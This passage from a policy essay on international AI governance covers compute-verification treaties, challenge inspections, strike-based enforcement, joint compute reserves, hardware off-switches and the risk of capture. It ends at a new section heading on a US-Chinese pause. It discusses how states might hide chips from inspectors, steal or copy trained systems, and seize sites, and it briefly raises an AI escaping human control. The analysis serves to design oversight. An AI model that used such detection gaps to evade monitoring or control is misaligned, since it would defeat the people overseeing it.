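Inspectors stationed at the declared sites would monitor them continuously, using tamper-proof cameras and measurements of electricity use and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check. The main task would be to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished system for its users. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could let a site serve customers while keeping it from training a large model. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

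Military and intelligence sites would face less intrusive inspection, with fewer visits by foreigners and more automatic monitoring. This exception makes the treaty easier for governments to accept, but it covers the sites where a government would be most likely to run a secret project.

Inspection would also become much harder if existing systems could do AI research themselves, because running them might then advance AI without any forbidden training. Inspectors would have to watch what people asked the systems to do, which Scher and colleagues warn could become more expensive or even impossible as AI improves. They wrote that the systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of doing AI research themselves, but newer systems have put that judgement in doubt.

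Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would face the strictest control. Under the November draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site, check the code against a list of permitted techniques and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. A British university that wanted to train a translation model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a week on 32 H100s, would need a Chinese official's signature unless the technical body had exempted such models. Under the website's more lenient version, a run would count as approved after 30 days without an answer, though the agency could extend that period.

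### Who would decide

The November draft creates an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. The technical body does the daily work under a director general, whom the council appoints for four years and can dismiss. In an emergency, the director general can act alone to tighten the limits on training, change the size of cluster that members must declare, or extend the restrictions on research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. The technical body can also, without a vote, pause a training run or order a site to switch off its chips, but either council member can veto its decisions.

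| | November 2025 draft | Text on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council |
| Most council decisions | Unanimous | Simple majority |
| Challenge inspections | Both council members must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Remote disabling of chips | Listed as a possible method | Not mentioned |
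| Amending the treaty | The council decides for everyone | Any member can block a change |
| Regular budget | Council members pay | All members pay |

Under the website's text, the permanent members of the Security Council would have no veto, so eight of the 15 members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site even if all five permanent members objected. It is hard to imagine either government signing that. The US Senate accepted challenge inspections for chemical weapons only with many conditions, and AI is worth far more to both countries.

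The November draft is more realistic about the two strongest members, but it would require much more of the others. Japan, for example, would have no vote on inspections of Japanese sites, and the two council members could rewrite the treaty without its consent. Scher and colleagues think that most countries would join because of American and Chinese influence, the benefits of membership and their own growing fear of AI. The draft allows more council members, and a country such as France or India would presumably demand a seat, but each new seat would bring another veto.

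### Challenge inspections that the suspect can block

A member that suspected secret AI work could take its evidence to the council. If the council approved an inspection, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the host would have to accept the inspectors, so the technical body would keep lists of approved names. No country would have to allow more than 20 of these challenge inspections a year.

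This is much faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before giving them access. It might be too fast for American law. If the Senate again required a criminal search warrant, a judge would have one day to decide instead of more than four.

Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the convention but reversed its voting rule. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it, and the accused country has no vote. In the November draft, one council member can stop an inspection, even of its own territory. China could therefore block an American request to visit a suspected site in China.

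The paper itself argues that without a credible threat of detection, governments may fear that their rivals will cheat. A veto would at least arouse suspicion. The United States and China would also keep using their own satellites and spies, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both of them. Each government might well learn where to look this way, but not what was inside a building if its owner refused entry.

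### From complaint to air strike

Both texts provide much the same steps after a suspected violation:

1. The accused country acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
3. Any member with credible evidence of forbidden work can take such actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
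4. The member publishes a statement of what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government.
5. The other members do not retaliate, and the council reviews the attack.

The third step requires no vote. A government that found its evidence credible could bomb another member's data centre and explain afterwards. This removes most of the decision delay that can ruin enforcement, but it lets the attacker judge the evidence, and the attacker may be as wrong as American officials were about Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002. Under the November draft, the council could censure a mistaken American or Chinese attack only if the attacker agreed.

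The texts justify such attacks under the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article covers self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments would dispute that training an AI system amounts to one, however dangerous the system.

Withdrawal would be much harder than under the NPT. A departing member would have to give a year's notice instead of three months, and surrender or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment before it left. If it later resumed forbidden work, it could still face attack. These rules would prevent a country from withdrawing legally and keeping its capabilities, as North Korea did, but only if that country cooperated in disarming itself. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice.

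### How much sovereignty the draft would take

The November draft's rules on challenge inspections and on switching off chips would bind ordinary members more tightly than the United States and China. The draft's other main powers would apply to everyone about equally.

| Power | The United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Registering clusters | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| Continuous inspection of declared sites | Step 3 | Step 3 |
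| Challenge inspections | Step 2, because either can veto one | Step 3 |
| Approving medium-sized training runs | Close to step 4, because the other's inspectors can refuse | Close to step 4 |
| Ordering chips off or disabling them remotely | Only with their consent | Step 4 for orders, and close to step 5 for remote disabling |
| Protective Actions | Close to step 5, but without an international force | The same |

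The power over training runs falls below step 4 because companies would still own their data centres. But they would need foreign permission to use their chips lawfully for such a run. That requirement was the main effect of international ownership in the 1946 plan. It would be a remarkable concession by the United States and China, because each would give the other's officials a say over its own companies, and no council vote could overrule those officials. Protective Actions are hard to place on the scale because members would agree in advance that they could be coerced, but each of the other governments would decide for itself whether to do it.

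### Who would act against a nuclear-armed member

The treaty would have inspectors but no troops, so the last steps of enforcement would depend on governments willing to take them. Against a small country without nuclear weapons, the threat is fairly believable. The United States and China could together cut off its chips, impose sanctions and, if necessary, destroy a data centre at little risk to themselves. Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, would have to take seriously a threat to cut their chip supplies but could doubt that anyone would bomb them.

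If the United States or China broke the treaty, only the other would be strong enough to act, and an air strike could start a nuclear war. The attacker could put little trust in the treaty's promise not to retaliate, because a government that had already broken the treaty would have no obvious reason to respect that clause.

The attacker would also have little time. Suppose a country with a million H100-equivalents in declared sites expels the inspectors. If it can use all the chips together, it will finish a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, in 12 days. The five days allowed for its explanation would take almost half that time. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They decided that the added safety was not clearly worth the loss of today's AI services, and were optimistic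 that good verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough. Between nuclear powers, the political will is more doubtful than the verification.

Disabling chips remotely could stop a violator without a strike. The November draft would let the council switch off chips if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing. But the council decides unanimously, so either of its first two members could veto the shutdown of its own chips. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would raise *p* considerably, since neither country would need a military strike or the council's approval to stop the other. It would also let each country cripple much of the other's economy in a dispute unrelated to AI.

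Such switches would also have to keep working in chips that the violator physically held. The paper relies on an earlier estimate that sufficiently secure devices would take two to five years to develop, and reports little progress since then. Keeping the chips in other countries or under joint control would avoid some of this difficulty, but governments would have to give up possession of them.

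The authors partly answer the problem of weak punishment. They believe superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it, so a government that agreed would gain nothing by cheating. *G* would be negative in the first condition for deterrence, and the inspectors would mainly have to reassure each government that its rivals were not racing. Enforcement matters most against a government that disagrees and expects to control what it builds. That government would see an enormous gain and a small chance of effective punishment. If it broke out of the treaty, its rival's most likely response would be to resume training too, starting the race the treaty was supposed to prevent.

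### What inspectors might never find

All of this assumes that inspectors know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how far that assumption can hold. (A GPU is the type of chip most often used for AI.) They divided the control of AI hardware into three problems: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, getting all new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. For each, they considered whether the available methods would still work as violations came to require fewer chips.

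They compared eight proposals, including the November draft, the verification studies by Harack and colleagues and by Wasil and colleagues, and a 2025 plan by Mauricio Baker and others with six largely independent layers of checks. Those layers use security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A violator would have to get past several layers at once.

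The eight proposals concentrate on chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the proposals' measures into 15 types for controlling monitored chips, 11 for new chips and 8 for finding hidden ones. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but two include no method for finding hidden sites. Only the November draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. The proposals also disagree about what to forbid. Four limit training, at thresholds from 10^24 FLOP in the November draft to 10^27 in the two most permissive.

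The search would begin with large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI on 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide:

- Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them.
- It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners.
- The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip does not necessarily reveal where it is. Epoch had identified facilities that held only about 15% of the chips, or 3 million, though it searched only for very large sites and used only public sources. Governments could also demand sales records and send inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret project, though it is not evidence that one exists.

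Inspectors could probably find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if no one is deliberately hiding them. Smaller sites quickly become harder to detect, because they resemble ordinary commercial buildings and there are far more buildings to check. If a government is actively hiding a site, inspectors might miss one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. The figure of 10,000 is based on a single study that used public data, so intelligence agencies may do better.

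A search from outside can reliably detect chips only in numbers more than 600 times the treaty's threshold of 16. For quantities in between, inspectors would have to depend on declarations, sales records, local police and informants. These may work well where the government wants to find the chips, but they would work much worse where the government is hiding them, which is the case that most worries its rivals.

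Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, hidden computing capacity is the first thing governments would lose control of. Inspectors can check a known chip whether it is one of a hundred or a hundred thousand. New chips come from a handful of suppliers, so governments could halt production in the worst case. But inspectors have to find an undeclared site before they can check it, and smaller sites are harder to find.

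The number of chips needed could fall quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years and 100 in four. Inspectors can probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips but probably not one of 100, so a cluster they had missed could become able to do this work without any new chips.

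That is why the November draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and some companies would have to accept resident auditors. The draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor many of them. But research is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a single discovery can undo years of limits. The draft cites an estimate that one 2017 invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A research ban might slow the fall in the amount of compute needed to violate the agreement, but inspectors could hardly guarantee that it would.

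Koopmanschap and Barten studied only what is technically feasible and left out how states would respond to a violation. This omission matters because they expect monitored chips to remain under control. They argue that an operator can always cut the power to a site, but a government that has expelled the inspectors can turn it back on. A great power with millions of declared chips would have no need to hide any, so control might fail first at its declared sites. Hidden sites are a greater worry with countries that want to stay in the treaty while they cheat.

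### The European Commission's power over AI models

The European Union already has an AI inspector above its national governments, the European Commission. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for them. It can demand documents from a provider. If these do not settle whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks to the Union as a whole.

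A provider must give the evaluators access to the model, which can include its source code. The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If a provider breaks the rules or refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For the EU's 27 member states this belongs at step 3, because no national government can veto an evaluation of a company on its territory. But they had pooled much of their sovereignty long before AI became an issue, and had for decades let the Commission fine companies under competition law, subject to review by a common court. The United States and China have no comparable shared institutions.

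The Commission has power over American and Chinese developers because they want to sell in Europe, not because their governments have transferred any sovereignty. A company that found the rules intolerable could leave the market. The act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its rules for providers apply to models that they place on the European market. It would therefore not cover a secret government project, which the November draft is mainly meant to prevent.

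By early October 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement power for only two months, which is too short a time to show whether it deters anyone. The Commission must give a provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine, so a fine in those two months would have been unusually quick. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

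## Computing power under joint international control

A government can expel inspectors and keep its data centres. Some proposals would therefore transfer the most important chips from national control to an international body, which could refuse computing power to a violator. A detailed 2026 plan proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). It would control most of the world's frontier compute (the chips that train and run the most capable AI systems) and develop those systems on behalf of its members.

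### What the organisation would control

The IOCCR would start with the existing large training centres and gradually bring the chips together at one or a few monitored sites in remote areas. Anyone doing AI research above a set amount of compute would have to do it there, and the limit would fall as better algorithms made small amounts of compute more useful. Members would run the organisation's AI systems on its chips for approved purposes, and the IOCCR would monitor everything that passed between those systems and the outside world. If the situation stabilised, members would regain control over a growing share of the chips. Quotas would then reflect population and need, so as not to make today's American lead permanent.

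The organisation would find new chips easier to control than chips already sold, which include perhaps a million whose location governments could not establish. Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking technically sufficient for new chips, because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips require and no one can build a secret factory for such chips today.

The plan models the IOCCR's executive on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community. In 1951 six Western European countries that had fought on opposite sides of the Second World War agreed to pool their coal and steel industries under the High Authority, which could make many decisions without asking each government. The IOCCR's executive would be similarly independent. Members would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliamentary body could dismiss them. A large enough minority of members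 could also order a pause in AI development over the executive's objections.

The European precedent shows that states can set up such a body quickly. The six signed their treaty eleven months after the French foreign minister proposed it, and the institutions began work about fifteen months later. But the six were neighbours under American military protection, and none could threaten the others with nuclear weapons. Supervising coal mines also gave the High Authority no military advantage over its members. The IOCCR, by contrast, would run the world's most capable AI systems, and its most important members would be the United States and China.

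If a member broke the rules, the IOCCR would withdraw access in stages. For a minor violation, the member would lose access to the most advanced AI systems, and for a more serious one, to all advanced systems. In the most serious cases, the IOCCR would also cut the member's access to general computing power. Each harsher step would need a larger vote.

This punishment would most hurt a country with no chips of its own, but such a country could hardly break out anyway. A state with a large secret data centre would lose much less. The plan assumes that members would gain so much from the common systems that none would rationally cheat. That may be true of a country that wants medicines and economic growth, but less so of a government that wants to dominate its rivals and thinks it can.

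### A shut-off that a minority could trigger

Withdrawing access would not stop a state that has seized the hardware from using it, so members would also hold remote off-switches. Under the plan, about 30% of the members might be enough to use them, though the threshold could be set above 50%. A low threshold would prevent a violator's allies from protecting it the way vetoes protected Syria in the Security Council.

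The same rule makes mistakes and abuse more likely. Suppose twenty members vote independently on whether to shut off a twenty-first. Each has a 40% chance of voting for the shut-off if the accusation is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The table gives the resulting chance of a shut-off for these invented numbers.

| | Six votes needed (30%) | Eleven votes needed (majority) |
|---|---|---|
| The accusation is true | 87% | 13% |
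| The accusation is false | 20% | under 0.1% |

In this example, the minority rule raises *p*, the violator's estimate of the chance of an effective response, from 13% to 87%, but it also shuts down one innocent member in five. Real governments would not decide independently, since allies tend to vote together, and this would increase the danger of abuse. In an organisation of 190 states, 57 votes would be enough, so the Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than 100 members, could switch off American chips on its own. Weighting votes by each country's share of compute would reassure the United States, but a country with more than 70% of the votes could then block any shut-off, and one with 30% could trigger one alone.

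The Chemical Weapons Convention has a comparable rule, under which about 27% of council members are enough to let a challenge inspection go ahead. Governments accepted this for inspections, which cause the host some embarrassment and perhaps reveal a few secrets, but a shut-off could stop much of a modern economy. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so a low threshold does not guarantee that governments will use the procedure.

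Nobody has built remote shut-off switches for AI computing hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main objection to them is political, because whoever controls them gains leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Researchers have suggested requiring several countries to agree before a shut-off, but have not designed such a system in detail.

As a last resort, individual members would keep the right to attack the sites, including with missiles. The sites would therefore be in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. The right to attack would also be the final check on the organisation, since members could destroy its computers even if it had blocked the switches and ignored their votes. Few members have missiles that could reach a distant site, so smaller members would depend mainly on the switches.

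The sites belong at step 4 of the sovereignty scale because a host could not lawfully use the chips for its own purposes. The shut-off and the right of attack bring the plan close to step 5. Unlike earlier plans for a standing force, this plan leaves much of the power to coerce with the members.

### The earlier plan for a single laboratory

The IOCCR builds on a plan for a single international laboratory. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that one institution have the sole right to develop advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. Members would ban everyone else's training runs above a limit, which the paper suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP, and would make cloud companies enforce it. They would also deny chips to countries that stayed out or broke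 the rules.

MAGIC would operate at a highly secure site cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would share its results with all members, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest in a footnote that MAGIC might also run a "compute bank" that outside users could access remotely. They did not work out how states would agree to the ban or enforce it.

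The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and the US military kept it from the public, but Soviet spies were reporting on it. Espionage would be a greater danger for MAGIC because a spy could copy the trained system, which would be a file, while the Soviet Union still had to build its own bomb factories.

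### Three things a compute reserve could do

Both plans combine uses of compute that are worth keeping apart:

- The keepers can hold chips so that no government has enough for a forbidden project. This is deterrence by denial.
- The keepers can supply computing power to states that follow the rules and cut off those that do not, which combines a supply reserve with a punishment.
- The keepers can use the chips themselves to stay ahead of a violator, so that it gains no lead.

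Whether the reserve can prevent a forbidden project depends on how much compute remains outside it. If the project needs 100,000 chips and the largest national stock is 50,000, a government would have to seize chips from the reserve or hide new ones. But if better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, the project would need only about 33,000 chips a year later, and the national stock would be enough. The IOCCR would therefore have to keep lowering the limit and collecting more chips, as the plan recognises. Eventually it would have to control computers that companies use for ordinary work.

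### Racing a violator

Racing a violator looks attractive because the reserve would probably finish first. The training-time formula given earlier puts a run of 10^27 FLOP at 117 days for a violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents and 12 days for a reserve with a million. If inspectors discovered the run on day 90, the reserve could start that day and still finish about two weeks ahead.

But under a treaty that bans such runs, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, the reserve's keepers would be building what the treaty forbids. If the danger is that the violator's system might escape human control, building a second one in a hurry would add another chance of disaster without protecting anyone from the first. A violator might also doubt that the keepers would carry out a threat that endangered them as much as everyone else.

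Racing makes more sense if the danger is that one country will have the system while its rivals do not. A violator that expected the reserve to finish first would have less to gain from cheating, so *G* would fall. Racing would only restore equality, which Iklé thought a weak deterrent, but it could still prevent a decisive lead.

To compete in such a race, the keepers would need data, code and staff ready to start a forbidden run on short notice, because two weeks is not enough time to recruit researchers and write training software. The reserve would then always be capable of breakout, and every member would have to trust the reserve's staff not to attempt it.

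MAGIC and the IOCCR would avoid the legal contradiction by permitting one organisation to develop what they forbid to everyone else. The practical problem remains, because MAGIC would stop building whenever it could not prove that its next system was safe, and a violator presumably would not. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that safer methods may be slower. MAGIC could therefore lose the race unless it dropped the precautions that justified its monopoly.

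Defence is a more promising use of the reserve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) mentions the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's call for an international "humanity defense organization" to manage the risks of dangerous AI. The IOCCR would likewise be allowed to use its systems to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to develop military technology that favours the defender.

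A reserve could run thousands of copies of a permitted AI system to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and engineers could fix those flaws. This work stays within a ban if the permitted systems are good enough to do it. It would be most useful before any violation, because fixes take time to install and a violator would have less to gain from attacking well-protected countries.

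It is less clear that permitted systems could defend against a much more capable one. Running more copies helps to search large amounts of code, but all of them may miss a flaw that a better system would notice. The keepers would then want an exemption to develop something stronger, which would turn the ban into a monopoly on that development. The American consultants of 1946 accepted such a monopoly for research on atomic explosives. Defensive work is also hard to separate from attack. A list of unrepaired flaws in the world's power grids would help attackers as much as engineers, so members would want to know who could read it.

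### A reserve that shrinks

A fixed stock of chips also loses its relative strength quickly. If the world's compute doubles every *d* months, a reserve that starts with a share *s* and receives no new chips has, after *t* months, a share of

*s* × 2^(−*t*/*d*).

If we assume that the world's total compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, and a fixed reserve that starts at 30% of the total falls to 7.5%. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown by roughly 4.5 times a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Total compute need not grow at that rate, because developers can also train larger systems by using more of their existing chips or using them for longer. The table therefore includes slower growth.

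| The world's compute doubles every | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 9 months | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| 12 months | 15% | 7.5% |

Even with the slowest growth in the table, the reserve would lose half its share in a year. To keep it at 30%, members would have to give it 30% of all new compute. If total compute doubled every six months, they would have to add three times the reserve's original capacity in the first year. Members would have to renew this commitment every year, and a great power that wanted to weaken the reserve could stop contributing.

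Uranium keeps much better than computing hardware. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan will hold as much usable fuel in ten years as it does today. A reactor also does not need twice as much fuel every six months to remain useful.

A treaty could slow the decline in the reserve's share by limiting chip production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow. If production stopped, the reserve would keep its share until chips wore out. A compute reserve therefore works better under a strict agreement than under one that lets the industry grow, although a strict agreement is harder to reach.

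An old reserve would remain dangerous even after it had become too small to win a race. Its chips would still perform as many operations as before, and better algorithms would let them train more capable systems. Members would have to destroy the old chips or guard them until the chips could no longer contribute to a forbidden project.

### Why nobody keeps chips only for punishment

Nobody appears to have proposed a stock of compute held solely to punish violations, as some American officials in 1946 suggested doing with atomic bombs. The IOCCR would punish by withholding compute that members normally use. MAGIC's compute bank would provide a service. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, recommends shared computing for Europe as a form of "surge capacity", so that Europe could quickly replace AI services if someone cut them off. That would protect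 European countries against coercion but would not let them punish anyone.

Cost may be one reason for the gap. At 2025 prices, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. If they sat idle for a year while the world's compute doubled twice, their share of it would fall by three quarters.

It is also unclear how the keepers would use a reserve of chips against a violator. They could run AI systems that attack the violator's computers, but a few skilled operators might do as much damage with far fewer chips. A bomb can destroy a forbidden plant directly, while chips can act only through the software they run. Withholding chips from the violator is simpler, and it requires control of the supply more than a large stock.

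### Access to new chips as a reward

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed this kind of control, calling it a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries that make advanced chips, or the equipment and materials for them, would refuse to export large quantities to any country unless an international AI agency had found that country compliant with the agency's safety rules. Belfield modeled the agreement on the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

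The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Chip companies give each advanced chip an identity number and report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thought that reports from six companies would be enough to begin with.
2. Each owner becomes responsible for the chips it holds, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal.
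4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries outside the agreement.

Belfield's central point is that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations replace them within years or even months, so a company that wants to compete has to keep buying. This rapid ageing makes a reserve of chips less useful, but it gives more leverage to whoever controls the supply. If a country with 10% of the world's compute lost access to new chips, and the world total doubled every six months, its share would fall to 2.5% after a year.

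Such a cut-off would hurt much more than exclusion from the IAEA's uranium bank, because the country would have almost nowhere else to buy. Belfield notes that each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. *L* in the first condition for deterrence could therefore be large, at least for a country whose economy needs AI.

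But the loss would come slowly. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents could still finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP within four months of the last delivery. Withholding new chips is therefore a good threat against a government that wants to remain competitive for years, but it is unlikely to deter one that thinks a single forbidden system will give it a decisive advantage.

The agreement would also do little to bring in China. Belfield expected that the agency would probably consist of American allies and that China would remain under export controls, though his agreement would at least offer China a way out of them. Sastry and colleagues warn that restricting access to compute can worsen international tensions and encourage the excluded countries to make their own chips. In 2024, Belfield thought that smuggling was small in scale and that a self-sufficient Chinese industry was years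 if not decades away. According to the IOCCR plan, the West's leverage over China will decline in the coming years, which would limit how long the agreement could influence the country it would most need to influence.

Other countries might resent the agreement, as many resent the NPT, because it would divide states into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those forbidden it. Belfield acknowledges this division and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large buyers that might object. But the Emirates accepted similar terms for nuclear power, so a buyer with few alternatives might still agree.

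### Guarantees built into the chips

States could get some of the benefits of joint control without moving their chips. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) studied how a security processor attached to each AI chip might keep any country from gaining a decisive lead. The processor would sit with the chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed or, in a stricter version, block work that broke an agreed rule.

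One paper describes seven ways to preserve the balance of power. States could, for example, limit the size of training runs or each country's total compute. A cap on total compute would need only a reliable system for tracking chips, but a country with better algorithms could still pull ahead. Countries could also share their leading systems, using security processors to let others run a system without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. The most ambitious options include a single international project, such as MAGIC.

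Another option is a mutual veto, similar to the paired switches that Scher and colleagues mention. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use it often. A country that was falling behind could threaten to use it and demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. The veto would avoid the IOCCR's voting problem, because each bloc could act without persuading anyone else, but it would also remove the protection a vote gives against a false accusation.

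Both blocs would have to trust the hardware. One solution is to fit two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. The blocs could also place one side's enclosure inside the other's. A country outside both blocs could trust the hardware if it thought the blocs were not working together. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they took apart one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 devices with hidden flaws. If only 100 devices were flawed, the chance would be about 10%.

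Inspecting a sample of chips would give some protection against secret training of a forbidden system, because a state would need many compromised chips to do it. Sampling would give almost no protection against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to copy a finished system out of its secure environment. The thief could then run the copy on any unregistered chips it had. Hardware guarantees would therefore be better at limiting new training than at keeping an existing system under control.

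Aarne and Petrie say balance-of-power guarantees are a lot to ask of the leading country, because it would have to give up most of its advantage. It might prefer to promise only that its AI would not threaten other countries' sovereignty, for instance by making their nuclear weapons useless. The leader could then keep the economic benefits, but other countries would have trouble verifying the promise. Some of the threatening technologies do not exist yet, and by the time someone invented them, the countries relying on the promise might be too far behind to respond.

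### If the host takes the site

A country that hosts joint compute could send soldiers to seize the site. The planners of 1946 relied on a strategic balance to guard against the same danger at atomic plants. Baruch expected about a year's warning there, but a compute site would give much less. If the host seized ten million working H100-equivalents, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 28 hours. The host might not need to train anything, because the organisation's best systems would already be on the site.

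Shut-offs would help only if the host could not avoid them by cutting the cables. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless a certificate is regularly renewed, so isolating the site would disable them once their certificates expired. Such certificates could also put the 30% rule into practice. In an organisation of twenty members, each renewal could require fifteen signatures, so six members could stop the chips by withholding theirs.

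How long certificates lasted would determine how much time the host had. If they were valid for a month, the host in this example could complete about twenty-five such runs. If they were valid for an hour, it could not finish one, but a network failure or a late signature could cut off computing for hospitals and banks that depended on the site. Members could require short certificates for training and allow longer ones for running finished systems, if the hardware could reliably distinguish the two.

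Expired certificates would not recover a system that the host had already copied, and destroying the site would be too late once a copy had left it. The organisation could encrypt its systems so that they ran only on approved chips, but the host would then need to break into only one of those chips. The time available to respond to the theft of a finished system could be a matter of hours.

The choice of host would involve the same trade-off as the choice of bases for an international army. Singapore could not match a superpower just by occupying MAGIC's laboratory, but it could not protect the laboratory from one either. The IOCCR would begin with existing training centres, many of which are in the United States. The United States would then be the host most able to use what it seized and the hardest for others to attack. If the chips were spread equally among five countries, each could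 seize only a fifth of them, but thieves would have five places from which to steal the best system.

### If someone captures the organisation

The IOCCR's own leaders could be as dangerous as a host. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, without anyone intending it. An organisation with most of the world's compute and a monopoly on developing AI would be well placed to become one. It could become more powerful than the governments that created it, because they would depend on its systems for research, defence and perhaps advice on how to supervise it.

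Under the plan, the IOCCR could use its most advanced systems only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences, and national authorities would watch its operations. If its leaders broke the rules, members could dismiss them or, without needing their cooperation, switch off the chips or bomb the sites. An attempt to take over would have to overcome all of these protections.

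But the protections would be weakest when the organisation was new. Under the plan, the executive would start out strong so that it could collect chips quickly, and the IOCCR would move towards a mainly monitoring role once trust had grown. The executive would therefore have the most power before anyone had tested the switches or the inspectors. Its leaders could also argue that the emergency had not ended, and members would struggle to judge this without the organisation's own experts.

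Secrecy would make supervision harder still. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments and face prison for revealing classified information. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. These rules would protect the systems from theft, but most members would have to rely on a few others to notice a takeover. Letting every member inspect the work would make a takeover easier to spot but would also give spies many more ways in.

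A large member could gradually gain control of the organisation without a coup, by supplying most of its staff, electricity or money. The minority shut-off protects the other members against this only if they can manage without the compute they would be switching off. A country that had moved its hospitals, banks and armed forces onto the IOCCR's systems would hesitate to vote for a shut-off, and the large member would know it.

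## A US-Chinese pause backed by national countermeasures

An international organisation that held the world's computing power could be captured. The United States and China could instead agree to pause their most advanced AI work, inspect each other, and rely on their own countermeasures if the other cheated. Schelling expected disarmed countries to deter each other in a similar way, by threatening to rearm.

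The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually known as Plan A, works this idea out in detail. The project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It is a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they would in real life and cheat when it benefits them. The story is therefore useful for testing how a deal would work, but it provides little evidence of whether an American government would sign one.

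China has the clearer reason to sign, because it is behind in the story and an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would give up a lead, and the plan predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Semafor reported that people who want faster AI development criticised the plan.

### What Plan A would pause

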